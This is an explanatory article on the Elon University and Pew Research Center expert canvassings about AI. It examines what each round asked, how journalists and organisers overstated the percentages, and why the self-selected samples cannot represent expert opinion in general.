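# How the Elon–Pew expert canvassings on AI have been used and criticised

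## What did the Elon–Pew canvassings ask about AI, and what did they report?

From 2004 to 2023, Elon University, a private university in North Carolina, and the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation in Washington, D.C., ran a series of studies on the future of digital life. They invited technologists, scholars, policy people and others with an interest to predict how digital technology would change the world, usually over the next decade or so, and published the answers. Artificial intelligence (AI) has been a main subject of the series since 2014. Elon now runs the series alone.

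The organisers call each study a canvassing, meaning an open invitation to many selected people to answer questions, with no claim that those who answer represent a larger group. Most of the AI rounds produced a percentage that could be mistaken for the view of "experts" in general, so it matters exactly what respondents agreed to when they picked an answer.

### The partnership

Lee Rainie, then director of Pew's internet research, visited Elon in 2000 and suggested that its faculty collect early predictions about the internet. His model was *Forecasting the Telephone*, by the MIT researcher Ithiel de Sola Pool. According to Elon University's *The Evolution of Imagining the Internet*, Pew later gave more than $30,000 to Janna Anderson, a communications professor at Elon, who built a database of more than 4,200 predictions that about 1,000 people made publicly between 1990 and 1995. In 2004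 the futurist Bruce Sterling suggested also putting questions to present-day experts. Rainie and Anderson did so and published the first report in January 2005. The organisers put people from the database on the invitation list and added thousands more over the next two decades.

Anderson directed Elon's Imagining the Internet Center, which handled the university's side of the work. Rainie moved to Elon after 24 years at Pew (Elon's pages give both 2023 and 2024 for the move), and in February 2024 the university relaunched the center as the Imagining the Digital Future Center, with Rainie as its head. Pew no longer takes part in the canvassings, according to the center's history of the series. Figures from the 2024, 2025 and 2026 rounds are therefore not Pew figures, even though the same two people led the work.

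### A percentage and a pile of essays

The organisers explained in Elon University's *The 2014 Survey* that they chose the word "canvassing" because the exercise was "not a representative, randomized survey". Invited people opt in and may pass the link on to others. Each round produces a headline figure, which is the percentage from a multiple-choice question that leads the report, and a large body of written explanations from respondents, some named and some anonymous.

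Respondents' written answers take up nearly all the space in the reports. Answers to the 2014 question on AI and jobs filled 250 single-spaced pages, while the main percentages take up five lines of the roughly 230-page report of June 2023. Some respondents pick an option without explaining it. In the round on human agency, 342 of 540 respondents explained their choice.

One canvassing can also produce several reports. The questionnaire behind the 2014 figure had eight questions and led to seven public reports, only one of them on AI and robotics. Elon called the 2024 round the 17th canvassing and the 2026 round the 52nd, presumably because the later number counts reports rather than canvassings.

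The table lists the eight reports in which AI is the subject or a major topic, with the figures the organisers published. It leaves out two 2017 reports, one on algorithms and one on job training, which touched on AI as part of a wider subject.

| Report | Answers collected | Respondents | Question in plain words | Target year | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2014 | Nov 2013–Jan 2014 | 1,896 | Will AI and robots have displaced more jobs than they have created? | 2025 | 48% yes, 52% no |
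| Dec 2018 | Summer 2018 | 979 | Will advancing AI leave most people better off than today? | 2030 | 63% yes, 37% no |
| June 2021 | June–July 2020 | 602 | Will most AI systems follow ethical principles focused mainly on the public good? | 2030 | 68% no, 32% yes |
| Feb 2023 | June–Aug 2022 | 540 | Will the design of AI systems let people easily control most technology-aided decisions in their lives? | 2035 | 56% no, 44% yes |
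| June 2023 | Dec 2022–Feb 2023 | 305 | What are the best and worst changes likely in digital life, and how do you feel about them? | 2035 | 42% equally excited and concerned, 37% more concerned, 18% more excited |
| Feb 2024 | Oct–Nov 2023 | 328 | Will AI's effect on each of 25 aspects of life be more positive or more negative? | 2040 | No single figure |
| Apr 2025 | Dec 2024–Feb 2025 | 301 | How much will AI change people's capacities and behaviour? | 2035 | 61% "considerable" (38%) or "dramatic" (23%) |
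| Apr 2026 | Dec 2025–Feb 2026 | 386 | How soon, if ever, will AI play a significantly larger role in daily life and key systems? | None fixed | 82% within 10 years |

In the Elon-only rounds, the number of respondents includes everyone who answered any part of the questionnaire. The percentages are based on fewer people, around 250 per question in 2024, 250 to 260 in 2025, and 330 to 360 in 2026. The February 2023 report came out about three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but its respondents had answered in the summer of 2022, before the release.

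### What a "yes" meant in 2014 and 2018

In the 2014 round, Elon and Pew told respondents that self-driving cars, digital agents and robots were advancing rapidly, then asked whether networked AI applications and robotic devices would "have displaced more jobs than they have created by 2025". Answering "yes" meant predicting a net loss of jobs, not necessarily mass unemployment, although many of the 48% who answered "yes" wrote that they feared it.

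A "no" answer committed people to even less. Vint Cerf of Google answered "no" because someone would have to make and service all the new devices. David Clark, a research scientist at MIT, doubted that machines would be truly autonomous in 12 years. Both answers count towards the 52%, though they describe very different versions of 2025. *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs*, Pew Research Center's edition of the same report, adds that the "no" group also expected robots and digital agents to take over many existing jobs. The two groups disagreed mainly about whether new work would make up for the old. Because people on both sides expected AI to eliminate jobs, it is a misreading to cite the 48% as the share of respondents who expected this.

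The 2018 question was longer and packed more into each answer. As Pew Research Center's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humans* (2018) records, respondents first read that some people expect mostly positive results from growing dependence on AI and others expect widespread difficulties. They then chose between two outcomes for 2030:

- AI will most likely enhance human capacities and empower people, so that most people are better off, most of the time, than they are today.
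- AI will most likely lessen human autonomy and agency so much that most people are not better off than they are today.

The 63% who chose the first outcome predicted that most people would be better off in 2030 than in 2018, which leaves room for a large minority who lose out. A "no" could mean that people would be worse off or merely no better off. Respondents who expected people to gain comfort but lose autonomy had to decide which mattered more.

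Pew summarised the 63% as respondents who "are hopeful", which is softer than the question's "most likely". By Elon University's count, 92% of respondents expressed concern in their written answers about at least one of a list of dangers that included job losses, surveillance and the erosion of democracy. Erik Brynjolfsson, then director of the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, thought it more likely than not that people would use AI to make the world better, but he also warned that it could concentrate wealth and power and create "even more horrifying weapons". The 63% is better read as the share of respondents who thought the gains would outweigh the harms, and it gives little indication of how large they thought those harms would be.

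### Ethics, control and mood, 2021 to 2023

Rainie, Anderson and Vogels (2021), in *Experts Doubt Ethical AI Design Will Be Broadly Adopted as the Norm*, reported the most lopsided result of the yes-or-no rounds. Asked whether most AI systems in organisations of all sorts would employ ethical principles "focused primarily on the public good" by 2030, 68% of respondents answered "no". This is easy to misquote as 68% expecting unethical AI, but a respondent who expected companies to follow decent rules while working mainly for profit would also have had good reason to answer "no". Many respondents wrote about motive, describing a field in which businesses seek profit, governments seek control and nobody agrees on what "ethical" means.

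For *The Future of Human Agency*, published in February 2023, Pew Research Center asked respondents whether, by 2035, smart machines, bots and AI systems would "be designed to allow humans to easily be in control" of most technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. The 56% who said "no" could still have expected people to keep control with some effort, or over a smaller share of decisions, so their answer was not a prediction that machines would take charge. Pew described the other 44% as people who "hope or expect" that such designs will come, although the option they chose stated that the systems "WILL" be designed that way.

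In *As AI Spreads, Experts Predict the Best and Worst Changes* (June 2023), Anderson and Rainie (2023) dropped the yes-or-no format. They asked two open questions, about the most beneficial and the most harmful changes likely by 2035, and then asked how respondents felt about what lay ahead. Despite the report's title, the questions concerned digital technology as a whole. The percentages measure how respondents felt, and those who were equally excited and concerned can be counted on either side. Anderson and Rainie added this 42% to the 37% who were more concerned and reported that 79% had worries. Adding the 42% to those who were more excited gives 60% who were at least as excited as they were concerned.

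### The Elon-only rounds

After the partnership ended, the questionnaires grew longer and dropped the single yes-or-no question. Rainie and Anderson (2024), in *A New Age of Enlightenment*, asked about AI's effect by 2040 on 25 aspects of life. The results range from health care, where 78% expected more good than harm, to privacy, where 79% expected more harm than good. The published percentages for criminal justice add up to 128, so at least one line of the results contains an error.

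The same questionnaire covered artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. Of the respondents, 45% thought it very or somewhat likely that scientists would agree by 2040 that AGI had arrived, and 49% thought it unlikely. When asked whether AGI could pose an existential risk to humanity, 48% said this was likely and 46% said it was unlikely. The question was whether AGI *could* pose such a risk "at some point in the future, probably beyond 2040", so the 48% is not an estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

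For the 2025 round, the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Being Human in 2035* reports that 61% of respondents expected considerable or dramatic change in human capacities and behaviour. Elon University's press release presented this finding under the headline *Technology experts worry about the future of being human* (2025), although the figure measures only the size of the expected change. Answers to a separate question about its direction were mixed: 50% expected changes for better and worse in fairly equal measure, 23% mostly for the worse and 16% mostly for the better. Respondents also rated 12 human traits individually. More of them expected harm than benefit for nine traits, including deep thinking, empathy and mental well-being, while more expected benefit than harm for curiosity, decision-making and creativity.

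Anderson and Rainie (2026), in *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, led with the finding that 82% of respondents expected AI to play a significantly larger role within 10 years. Some 56% said AI would influence, guide or control most or nearly all human activity and decisions, but this figure has no common date because each respondent answered for the period they had chosen in the previous question. While 45% expected most people to be only "a little" or "not at all" resilient, 53% expected them to be somewhat or very resilient.

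The full results, in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements*, are also safer to quote than the web summary. According to the summary, 13% of respondents expected the change in 20 to 30 years, but the option they chose read "10 to 20 years". The center also asked essay writers a question that would not have applied in 2014, about whether they had used a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Of the 197 who answered, 26% said they had used one for at least part of their essay.

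### Polls that people confuse with the canvassings

The Elon center also polls the American public, often on the same topics and with the same authors. The first poll paired with a canvassing accompanied the 2024 report. The research firm Ipsos questioned 1,021 US adults in October 2023, using a panel that it recruits by selecting telephone numbers and home addresses at random. Unlike a canvassing, the poll used a probability sample, which is drawn at random from a defined population, so its results can be generalised to that population within a stated margin of error.

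Confusing the canvassed experts' views with the public's can change the finding. In July 2025 the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) asked a probability sample of 1,005 US adults about the 12 human traits. The public expected more harm than good for all 12, including the three on which the experts had been hopeful.

The September 2026 poll is currently the most likely source of confusion. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) described it as a follow-up to that year's canvassing, but it surveyed the public, not experts. In it, 69% of US adults said that AI would weaken bonds between people a lot or somewhat, and 64% agreed that it would undermine people's sense of purpose. The center's polls also don't all use the same method or population. For *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), YouGov interviewed 1,000 members of online panels, all adults who already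 used AI for emotional or social purposes.

In 2025, Pew published a survey of AI experts without Elon's involvement. The survey is not part of the canvassing series, although descriptions of both are likely to mention "Pew" and "AI experts" together.

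## How did journalists, policymakers and scholars use the findings?

Reporters could see the caveat about sampling on the first page of findings in the 2014 report on AI and jobs. Pew Research Center repeated it in a later section, adding that the results were "not projectable to any population other than the individuals" who took part. But Pew also made the caveat easy to forget by calling the respondents "these experts" and the exercise "this survey" in the same report, although the invitation had gone to more than 12,000 "experts and members of the interested public".

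People have used the findings in three ways. Some reported a percentage as the view of experts in general. Others reported it as the view of the respondents, which is all the organisers claimed. Many quoted a single remark and left the percentages out. The caveat about sampling hardly matters for a single remark, but readers need to know that it is one person's view.

### The 2014 split on jobs

In the Associated Press (AP) article *US study*, Radnovich (2014) reported that "nearly 1,900 experts and other respondents" were divided. The article's last sentence kept the caveat that the study represented only those who chose to respond, but this had no effect on the headlines and captions. A photo caption referred to the views of "nearly 2,000 experts", and the political news site Talking Points Memo ran the AP text as *Experts Split If Robots Will Usurp Human Workers By 2025*.

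Radnovich also changed the majority's answer, writing that 52% said technology "will create more jobs than it destroys", though the "no" option only ruled out a net loss. Fortune's *Robots could soon be in your office … and your bedroom* made the same change. It correctly gave the figure as 52% "of the 1,896 people polled", but left out the caveat and described the answer as a belief that robots would be a net positive for the economy and the job market.

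Writers also overstated what the 48% believed. Pew had reported that "many" of this group were worried about inequality, mass unemployment and a breakdown of the social order, but Claire Cain Miller of the New York Times attributed the worry to the whole group. In the extract in The Dish's *Will Machines Destroy The Jobs Market?* (2014), she wrote that they feared widespread unemployment and "violent uprisings", particularly if policymakers and educational institutions failed to step in. The Week's *Will a robot steal your job?* condensed Miller's article, dropped her condition and reported that 48% of those polled believed many jobs would vanish, "resulting in" inequality and uprisings. Pew never counted how many respondents expected those consequences. This error is worse than a missing caveat about the sample, because even a perfect sample would not have made the sentence true.

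Miller's article also presented the canvassing as the opinion of an industry. According to The Week, she wrote that Silicon Valley was "evenly split" between expecting a robot-led coup and a leisure-filled utopia. Only 8% of respondents had identified themselves as technology developers or administrators and 9% as entrepreneurs or business leaders, while 10% were authors, editors or journalists. Pew reported that 84% were in North America but gave no more specific location. Another writer quoted in The Dish described the same respondents as "economists, management scientists, industry analysts, and policy thinkers", and found their lack of consensus startling.

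In *Experts have no idea if robots will steal your job*, written for Harvard Business Review, Walter Frick (2014) took the even split as a sign that nobody knew what would happen. The Irish Times republished his argument. Frick wrote that earlier fears of mass unemployment had not come true because demand kept growing and workers learned new skills, but that Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee had argued in *The Second Machine Age* that digital change might now be too fast for that pattern to hold. He added that forecasts of which jobs are safe also had a poor record. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane expected driving to remain human work, but ten years later the development of self-driving cars was well under way. Frick concluded that no one should take comfort from the divided opinion.

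His reading depends less on the sample being representative than Miller's does, because a group of volunteers can show that informed people disagree even if it can't show that experts as a whole divide 48 to 52. Aaron Smith, the Pew researcher who worked on the report, told the AP that respondents in earlier rounds had tended towards consensus, which gives some support to treating the split as news. The blog The Question Concerning Technology (2014) also took the split as evidence of how poorly anyone can foresee the effects of automation. Disagreement is not quite the same as ignorance, though, because two people can confidently hold opposite views and one of them may have good reasons.

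Frick got the number of respondents wrong. He wrote that "2,551 experts surveyed" were divided over the jobs question, and both The Irish Times and the robotics site Robohub repeated the figure. According to Pew's report, 2,551 people answered at least one of the questionnaire's eight questions, but only 1,896 answered the one about jobs. The error doesn't affect the percentages, but a reader who applied the 48% to Frick's total would get about 1,220 pessimists instead of 910. Frick also called all the respondents experts, and the republished version carries no caveat.

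Bloggers' treatment of the result varied in much the same way. The law professor Josh Blackman introduced it as a "detailed survey of experts" and then copied out Pew's key findings, including the full wording of the question (Blackman 2014). Barker, in *Pew Report on the Effect of Technology on Jobs*, kept the caveat in a bracket, explaining that "canvassing" meant "not scientific survey" and telling readers where to find the methodology.

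### How Boyd's and Cerf's remarks spread

One of the most repeated sentences from 2014 was a prediction by Stowe Boyd, lead researcher at the technology analysis firm Gigaom Research, that "robotic sex partners will be a commonplace", although a source of scorn and division. He was answering a bonus question about how far AI and robots would be part of ordinary life by 2025, which the organisers asked in addition to the jobs question behind the headline figure. Boyd also predicted that teenagers would no longer deliver pizza, that robotic vehicles would raise food on small urban farms, and that AI systems would review X-rays, leaving people to settle cases where the systems gave different results.

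Within days, headline writers had turned Boyd's prediction about robot sex partners into a finding. The Daily Dot published Dickson's *New report says we're all going to have sex with robots*, which credited another site, Pando Daily. The Philippine broadcaster GMA published Locsin's *Robot sex workers may be commonplace by 2025* under a headline that named Pew Research as the source. Locsin had taken the quotation from the technology site ExtremeTech, which had speculated that robots would put sex workers out of a job. By the time GMA published its headline, Boyd's "partners" had become workers. BroBible's *We Are 11 Years Away*, also based on ExtremeTech, opened by joking that Pew had released a report on robots having sex with people, then admitted "Sort of."

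These articles named Boyd further down, so anyone who read that far could see that the prediction came from one person. This became harder to see as other sites repeated the story. Riley's *Wait, You're Not Having Sex With Robots Yet?*, written for Bustle, drew on the Daily Dot and HuffPost. It called Boyd "lead researcher" without mentioning Gigaom, which makes him sound like the head of the Pew study. In its version of his quotation, the robots "become commonplace", and the same altered wording appears in MacSurfer's column *In 2025, our lovers will be robots*. The change doesn't distort the meaning, but it suggests that the writers copied other coverage rather than the report.

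These articles also misreported the jobs result. Dickson wrote that 52% did not expect technology to be advanced enough by 2025 to replace many workers. Some respondents argued that, but it was only one of five arguments that Pew listed on that side, and the first was that technology had always created jobs.

Frank Tobe, publisher of The Robot Report, complained in Robohub's *Finally somebody debunks the Pew Research Center* (2014) that much of the attention had gone to jobs and sexbots, though the report barely mentioned sexbots. He recommended a Popular Science article by Erik Sofge that attacked the prediction itself. But not every such headline came from the canvassing. According to Know Your Meme, the better-known meme about sex with robots by 2025 goes back to the futurologist Ian Pearson and a report by Bondara, a British sex toy retailer.

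Boyd also asked a more serious question, which was quoted for longer. If most people have no work, "What are people for"? The AP quoted it near the end of its report. Independent Institute's *Google Scientist Takes On "Robogeddon"*, a post from a free-market think tank, later used it as an example of the pessimistic view. The post contrasted it with a 2017 talk by Fei-Fei Li, chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, and introduced her side with the claim that technology had been "a job creator overall, not a job destroyer" throughout history. Pew had used almost the same words in 2014 as the heading for the optimists' first argument.

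The remark directly under that heading came from Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers and by then a vice president at Google. "Historically, technology has created more jobs than it destroys," he wrote, and he saw no reason to expect otherwise this time. Nextgov's *The Robots Are Coming, but Are They Really Taking Our Jobs?* (2014) called the optimistic view "a common refrain in the technology sector" and quoted Cerf to illustrate it. It then questioned his view, on the grounds that workers trained in the old ways may suffer even if the economy as a whole recovers. The article appears to be the one that The Week and The Dish credit to Adrienne LaFrance of The Atlantic. The Week's summary leaves out the link to the technology sector, so the belief that robots will probably leave people better off reads as LaFrance's own.

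Afflictor's blog post *There Are More And More 'Surplus Humans'* took a similar pair of quotations from Miller's article, labelled them "most utopian" and "most dystopian", and gave no percentages. The "most utopian" remark was from Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, on how welcome the dishwasher and the washing machine had been. His full answer in the report is more cautious than the label. He begins by answering yes *if* displacing jobs means eliminating dull and unpleasant work, and ends by predicting a shorter working week and about the same number of jobs.

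The organisers encouraged people to quote in this way. Pew made graphics of single remarks by seven named respondents in the 2014 report, including Boyd, for people to download and embed. For the next big AI round, it published a whole page of them, *Shareable quotes from experts about artificial intelligence and the future of humans* (2018). The page explained that 979 people had answered a canvassing, but people who see only a shared quotation don't see that explanation.

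### From 2018 to 2026

The 2018 result was less even, 63% to 37%, and journalists could make it sound hopeful or alarming without changing the figures. The Hill's *Pew study* led with the majority of AI experts who believed AI would have a positive impact by 2030. Axios' *The AI crossroads* (2018) reported that "fewer than two-thirds" of tech experts expected most people to be better off, while the South China Morning Post's *AI in 2030* reported "nearly two-thirds". VentureBeat (2018) opened with the 37% "of technologists" who believed that most people would not be better off.

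These accounts all report the arithmetic fairly. *37% of Tech Experts Worry Artificial Intelligence Will Make Humanity Worse* (Kelleher, 2018) does not, because a "no" did not have to mean "worse". Kelleher, writing for Fortune, also called the respondents "AI experts" just before quoting Pew's own description of them, which includes business and policy leaders and activists. The Hill and the technology blogger Irving Wladawsky-Berger used the same label. Wladawsky-Berger was otherwise careful to give the result as "63% of respondents", and he summarised their worries and proposals at length, but he left out the caveat. The South China Morning Post used the verb "canvassed" and mentioned that some respondents had stayed anonymous.

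The organisers made the broadest claim. Elon University's announcement, *Elon's Imagining the Internet Center & Pew Research Center release new study*, began with "Experts say" and stated that AI "will make most people better off over the next decade", without giving a percentage or mentioning the 37%. Its subheading described a survey of "nearly 1,000 leading technologists", and only the next paragraph called the work a "non-scientific canvassing". Digital Watch's *Study looks into the effect of AI on the future of humans*, a notice on a digital policy site, repeated the opening claim almost word for word and attributed it to "experts". It is hard to fault Digital Watch for this, since the announcement had already overstated the result.

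Journalists treated rounds on other subjects the same way. Axios' *How automation could endanger capitalism*, which covered a round with more than 1,400 respondents, correctly limited its percentages to "those polled". But it also put a full sentence about technology overwhelming labour markets in quotation marks and attributed it to 30% of respondents, as if some 400 people had written the same words.

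Elon has kept "experts" in its titles since Pew left. The title page of the 2025 report by the Imagining the Digital Future Center has "Experts Predict Significant Change", and in 2026 Anderson and Rainie used "Experts Call for Radical Change". Neither phrase gives a number or indicates that the experts are the ones who happened to answer. When the futurist Tracey Follows interviewed Rainie about the 2026 report for the podcast The Future of You, however, her introduction in the notes said that the center had invited more than 4,000 experts, that 386 responded and that 251 of them wrote answers. The introduction didn't include a caveat about sampling, but its figures show listeners how small a share of those invited took part.

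### Think tanks and teachers

People who write for policymakers mostly used the canvassings to open an argument and relied on other evidence to settle it. The day after the 2014 report came out, the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Technology may not reduce employment but still affect jobs* described the even split among "about 1,900 experts". The think tank noted that economic projections have a poor record and turned to the history of the labour market, which it considered a better and more reassuring guide. It attributed the percentages to experts Pew had "interviewed", although respondents had filled in an online form. It also repeated the AP and Fortune's error of reporting that half of them expected technology to be a net creator of jobs.

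That argument does not depend on the sample being representative. If the split had been 60 to 40, the think tank could have made the same case from the same history. The Independent Institute used Boyd in a similar way, since it needed someone to state the pessimistic view and he had done so memorably. Neither organisation is part of a government, so their posts are evidence that the canvassings reached policy debate, not that officials relied on them.

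The lack of a representative sample matters even less in teaching, where a course can use the experts' answers as material for debate and rely little on the 63% figure. Saylor Academy's *Survey X*, a reading for an online course, presents the 2018 results as a "large-scale canvassing" and asks students whether the results leave them fearful or hopeful, whether they agree with the experts, and what they would add to the lists of concerns and solutions.

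## Do the percentages represent what experts think?

The percentages represent the people who answered, as the organisers say in their notes on method. Treating them as the opinion of experts in general means assuming that the people invited resemble experts as a whole, and that those who replied resemble those who didn't. The organisers' account of how they recruit people gives reason to doubt both.

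### From the invitation list to the answers

Pew Research Center's *About this canvassing of experts* (2018) describes the recruitment for that year's AI question. The organisers started with people they had identified for earlier rounds, then added people with a "proven interest" in the topic, among them AI researchers, developers and business leaders at universities and companies such as Oxford, MIT, Google and Microsoft. They also invited government staff, think-tank researchers, graduate students and members of civil society groups. In all, they invited more than 10,000 "experts and members of the interested public", a small percentage of whom passed the link on to others.

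Of the 985 people who answered at least part of the canvassing, 979 answered the question about AI, but 25 of them chose neither option. The published figures of 63% and 37% add up to 100%, so the organisers evidently left those 25 out of the calculation. Including them would have reduced the optimists' share to about 61%.

Recruitment in 2014 was looser. The organisers wrote to their list of targeted experts, but Pew Research Center also sent the questionnaire to email lists for internet researchers and to the mailing list of its own Internet Project. The report counted subscribers who filled it in among its 1,896 "experts". In the key findings, however, Pew mentioned only the targeted experts, whom it had identified because they were "widely quoted as technology builders and analysts" or had made insightful predictions in earlier rounds.

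The table compares four of the AI rounds. The fourth column is only a rough guide to the response rate, because some respondents received the link from someone else.

| Round | Invited | Answered | Answers per 100 invitations | Based in North America |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Over 12,000 | 1,896 | Under 16 | 84% |
| 2018 | Over 10,000 | 979 | Under 10 | About 70% of the 519 who gave their background |
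| 2021 | Over 10,000 | 602 | About 6 | 77% of the 591 who gave their background |
| 2026 | Over 4,000 | 386 | Under 10 | 62% of the 269 who gave their location |

The organisers know little about many of the people who answered. About half of the 2018 respondents chose to remain anonymous, and only 519 answered the questions about their background. Of those, 33% were professors or teachers, 17% research scientists and 13% futurists or consultants. Technology developers and administrators made up 8%, or about 40 people. The organisers asked for each person's "primary area of internet interest", but AI was not among the published categories, so the answers don't show how many respondents worked on it.

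The background figures for 2021 are even harder to interpret. Rainie and colleagues write that 591 people, or 65% of respondents, answered at least one background question, which implies a total of about 900. But only 602 people answered the question about ethical AI. The background figures apparently cover everyone in that year's canvassing, which also produced a report on life after the pandemic.

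For 2026 the Imagining the Digital Future Center rebuilt much of its list, adding 2,000 people in the second half of 2025. Anderson and Rainie open their summary by stating that the "vast majority of expert respondents" said humans need to build a resilience infrastructure. None of the published multiple-choice questions covered this, so the statement must come from the written answers. The full report counts 251 of these, and the center's methodology page 249. Even if all 251 writers had agreed, they would have made up only 65% of the respondents. The essay prompt also asked what actions "we" must take "right now" to reinforce resilience, which made calls for action likely.

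### Why more answers would not help

Self-selection distorts the result when people with certain views are more likely to reply than others. Suppose the organisers had invited 10,000 people in 2018, half of them optimists and half pessimists, and nobody had forwarded the link. If 12.3% of the optimists and 7.2% of the pessimists had replied, the organisers would have received 615 optimistic answers and 360 pessimistic ones. The total of 975 is almost exactly the number they actually received. In this example, 63% of the answers would be optimistic even though half the people invited were pessimists.

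The 63% could also understate the share of optimists on the list. If the list had three optimists for every pessimist, reply rates of 8.2% for the optimists and 14.5% for the pessimists would again produce 63%. The published results don't show which case is closer to the truth, or whether the two groups replied at the same rate.

Inviting ten times as many people would not make the result more accurate if the reply rates stayed the same. The organisers would have nearly 10,000 answers, and 63% of them would still be optimistic. In a random sample, the extra answers would cut the margin of error from about three percentage points to one. But that margin covers only chance differences in who is selected. The error here comes from who decides to reply, so a smaller margin would make a wrong figure look more precise.

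Persuading a larger share of the list to answer would help more, as would following up some of the people who didn't reply and comparing their views with those of the people who did. In the example, about 9,000 people didn't reply, so the true share of optimists on the list could in principle be anywhere from 6% to 96%. Both extremes are implausible, but narrowing the range requires outside evidence or a judgement about who replies.

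### Who counts as an expert, and who is missing

Doug Hill, who writes the blog The Question Concerning Technology, raised a different objection a week after the 2014 report came out. In *A critical review of Pew's survey on automation and jobs* (2014), he acknowledged that the organisers had warned readers not to mistake the results for a poll. But he wrote that they had not mentioned that some respondents did not seem to have "any genuine expertise on the subject at hand", or that some of the answers made little sense. Frank Tobe hinted at the same doubt in Robohub by putting "experts" in quotation marks.

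The recruitment through mailing lists supports Hill, and so do some of his examples. He described Geoff Livingston, one of 30 people Pew had named as "key respondents", as a marketing expert. He also quoted a consultant whose website didn't make clear whom he worked for. The 2018 list of key respondents includes a former director of Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, but also the chief financial officer of Netflix and a former director of digital at the satirical newspaper The Onion.

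But Hill's own judgements show how hard it is to say who is qualified. He gave his prize for the "single smartest comment" to John Markoff, a science writer at the New York Times, and he sided with a journalism professor against Hal Varian, Google's chief economist. Varian was better qualified than most to discuss work and wages, but Hill thought his argument was bad. The 2014 question called for knowledge of robotics, labour markets and business, and few people are expert in all three. Hill's objection is therefore strongest against calling the respondents experts. A thoughtful answer from a non-specialist may be worth reading, but it shouldn't count towards a percentage that the organisers attribute to experts.

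In a 2014 column for the Guardian, Jess Zimmerman counted only two women among Pew's 30 key respondents and called for the views of the workers whose jobs were at stake. Her count is right. The two were danah boyd, a social scientist at Microsoft, and Amy Webb, who ran a strategy firm. Pew chose those 30 names, so they don't show the proportion of women among all 1,896 respondents, and its notes on method gave no breakdown by sex. In 2021 the organisers published a breakdown, in which 70% of those who gave their background were men.

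Even a perfect sample of technologists would not meet Zimmerman's other request, because it would leave out the cashiers and drivers whose work the technologists were discussing.

### Do the disclaimers answer the critics?

The organisers' answers to these objections appear in their standing statements of method, not in replies to named critics. Pew had published the 2014 statement before Hill wrote his post. In 2018 and 2021 the organisers repeated its "not projectable" caveat, and Pew Research Center (2021) also put a warning near the front of the report, under the heading "How we did this". In 2026 the Imagining the Digital Future Center still called the exercise non-scientific and the sample non-random, but its statement of method no longer includes the sentence about projecting the results.

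In these statements, the organisers disclose the weakness of the sample. They never offered the canvassings as polls, so it is unfair to judge the canvassings as failed polls. But the statements don't answer Hill's objection, because a person can accept that the results cover only the respondents and still ask why the organisers call all of them experts.

The titles are harder to defend. "Experts Doubt Ethical AI Design Will Be Broadly Adopted" can mean that some experts doubt it, which is true, or that experts in general do, which a canvassing can't establish. Most readers will take it the second way, though the doubters were about 410 people. In its one-sentence summary of the 2018 report, Pew Research Center made the same "Experts say" claim as Elon's announcement and added only that many had concerns.

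People who read only a report's title won't see a caveat inside it. The organisers could have avoided this problem by putting "respondents" or a number in the title.

From 2024 the Elon center could also compare the canvassing with a poll of the public. Rainie announced that year's results in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), calling the combination "two-pronged research into public and elite opinion". More than half of the US adults in the center's random-sample poll expected AI to have negative consequences for their employment opportunities. The poll partly meets Zimmerman's request, but it covered adults in general rather than the workers most exposed to automation.

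The experts were still volunteers, so when the center compares their percentages with the poll's, part of any gap may come from which experts chose to answer.

### How Pew surveys the public and AI experts now

Rainie and colleagues called the 2021 canvassing group an "opt-in sample", but Pew has since said that it doesn't use opt-in surveys. "We don't use opt-in surveys at Pew Research Center," Courtney Kennedy, its vice president of methods and innovation, said in a Pew *Q&A* on threats to polling published in May 2026. She explained that Pew picks US home addresses at random and that people can't sign up or nominate themselves.

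Kennedy was discussing polls of the US public, so her remark is not a verdict on the canvassings. She made it about three years after Pew's last report with Elon, and her main worry was people who give false answers to collect a reward. Pew still runs opt-in surveys to study their flaws. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) reported on one with 11,114 respondents, 10% of whom claimed to have visited the International Space Station. Such fraud is a much smaller worry in a canvassing, where many respondents write essays under their own names. Kennedy also said that opt-in polls can sometimes match random ones when they measure the opinion of all adults, and that a random sample does not guarantee a good poll.

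Pew's usual method needs a list of nearly everyone in the population, and no such list of AI experts exists. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), Pew therefore built its own sampling frame, or list of people to draw from, using the names of authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences held in 2023 and 2024. The conferences covered business, policy and ethics as well as research. Pew identified 8,377 people who seemed to live in the United States and found email addresses for 7,933. Participants had to confirm that they lived in the country and that their work or research related to AI.

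This answers much of Hill's objection. Readers may dislike the definition of an expert, but they can see what it is and whom it leaves out, including engineers who never publish or speak at conferences and everyone outside the United States.

Inviting people from a list does not remove self-selection. The first invitations produced so few answers that the researchers paused, rewrote the invitation and tested a $25 gift card, which they then offered to everyone. After three reminders, 1,013 people had completed the survey, or 12% of the list, only slightly above the response rate of the 2018 canvassing. Of the respondents, 74% were men and 40% were students.

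McClain and colleagues say that the results represent only the experts who responded, and repeat this in the notes under their charts. They did not weight the answers, because nobody has reliable figures on the make-up of AI experts as a whole. It is therefore odd that they also give a margin of sampling error of 3.1 points, which readers may take to mean that the results apply to all AI experts.

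Zimmerman was right to ask who had answered, because the make-up of the group affects the percentages. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, but the share was 63% among men and 36% among women. If equal numbers of men and women had answered, the total would have been about 50%. That isn't necessarily a better estimate, since the field may well be mostly male.

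The choice of experts may matter even more. In the canvassing published in June 2023, 37% of respondents were more concerned than excited and 18% were more excited than concerned. Among the conference experts, 15% were more concerned and 47% were more excited. The canvassing asked about changes in digital life by 2035, while the survey of conference experts, more than a year later, asked about the growing use of AI in daily life, so it is impossible to tell how much of the reversal is due to the choice of experts. But Pew published both sets of figures as the views of "experts", and a writer could cite the first to show that experts are worried about the future and the second to show that they are enthusiastic.

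## Can a count of expert opinions serve as a forecast?

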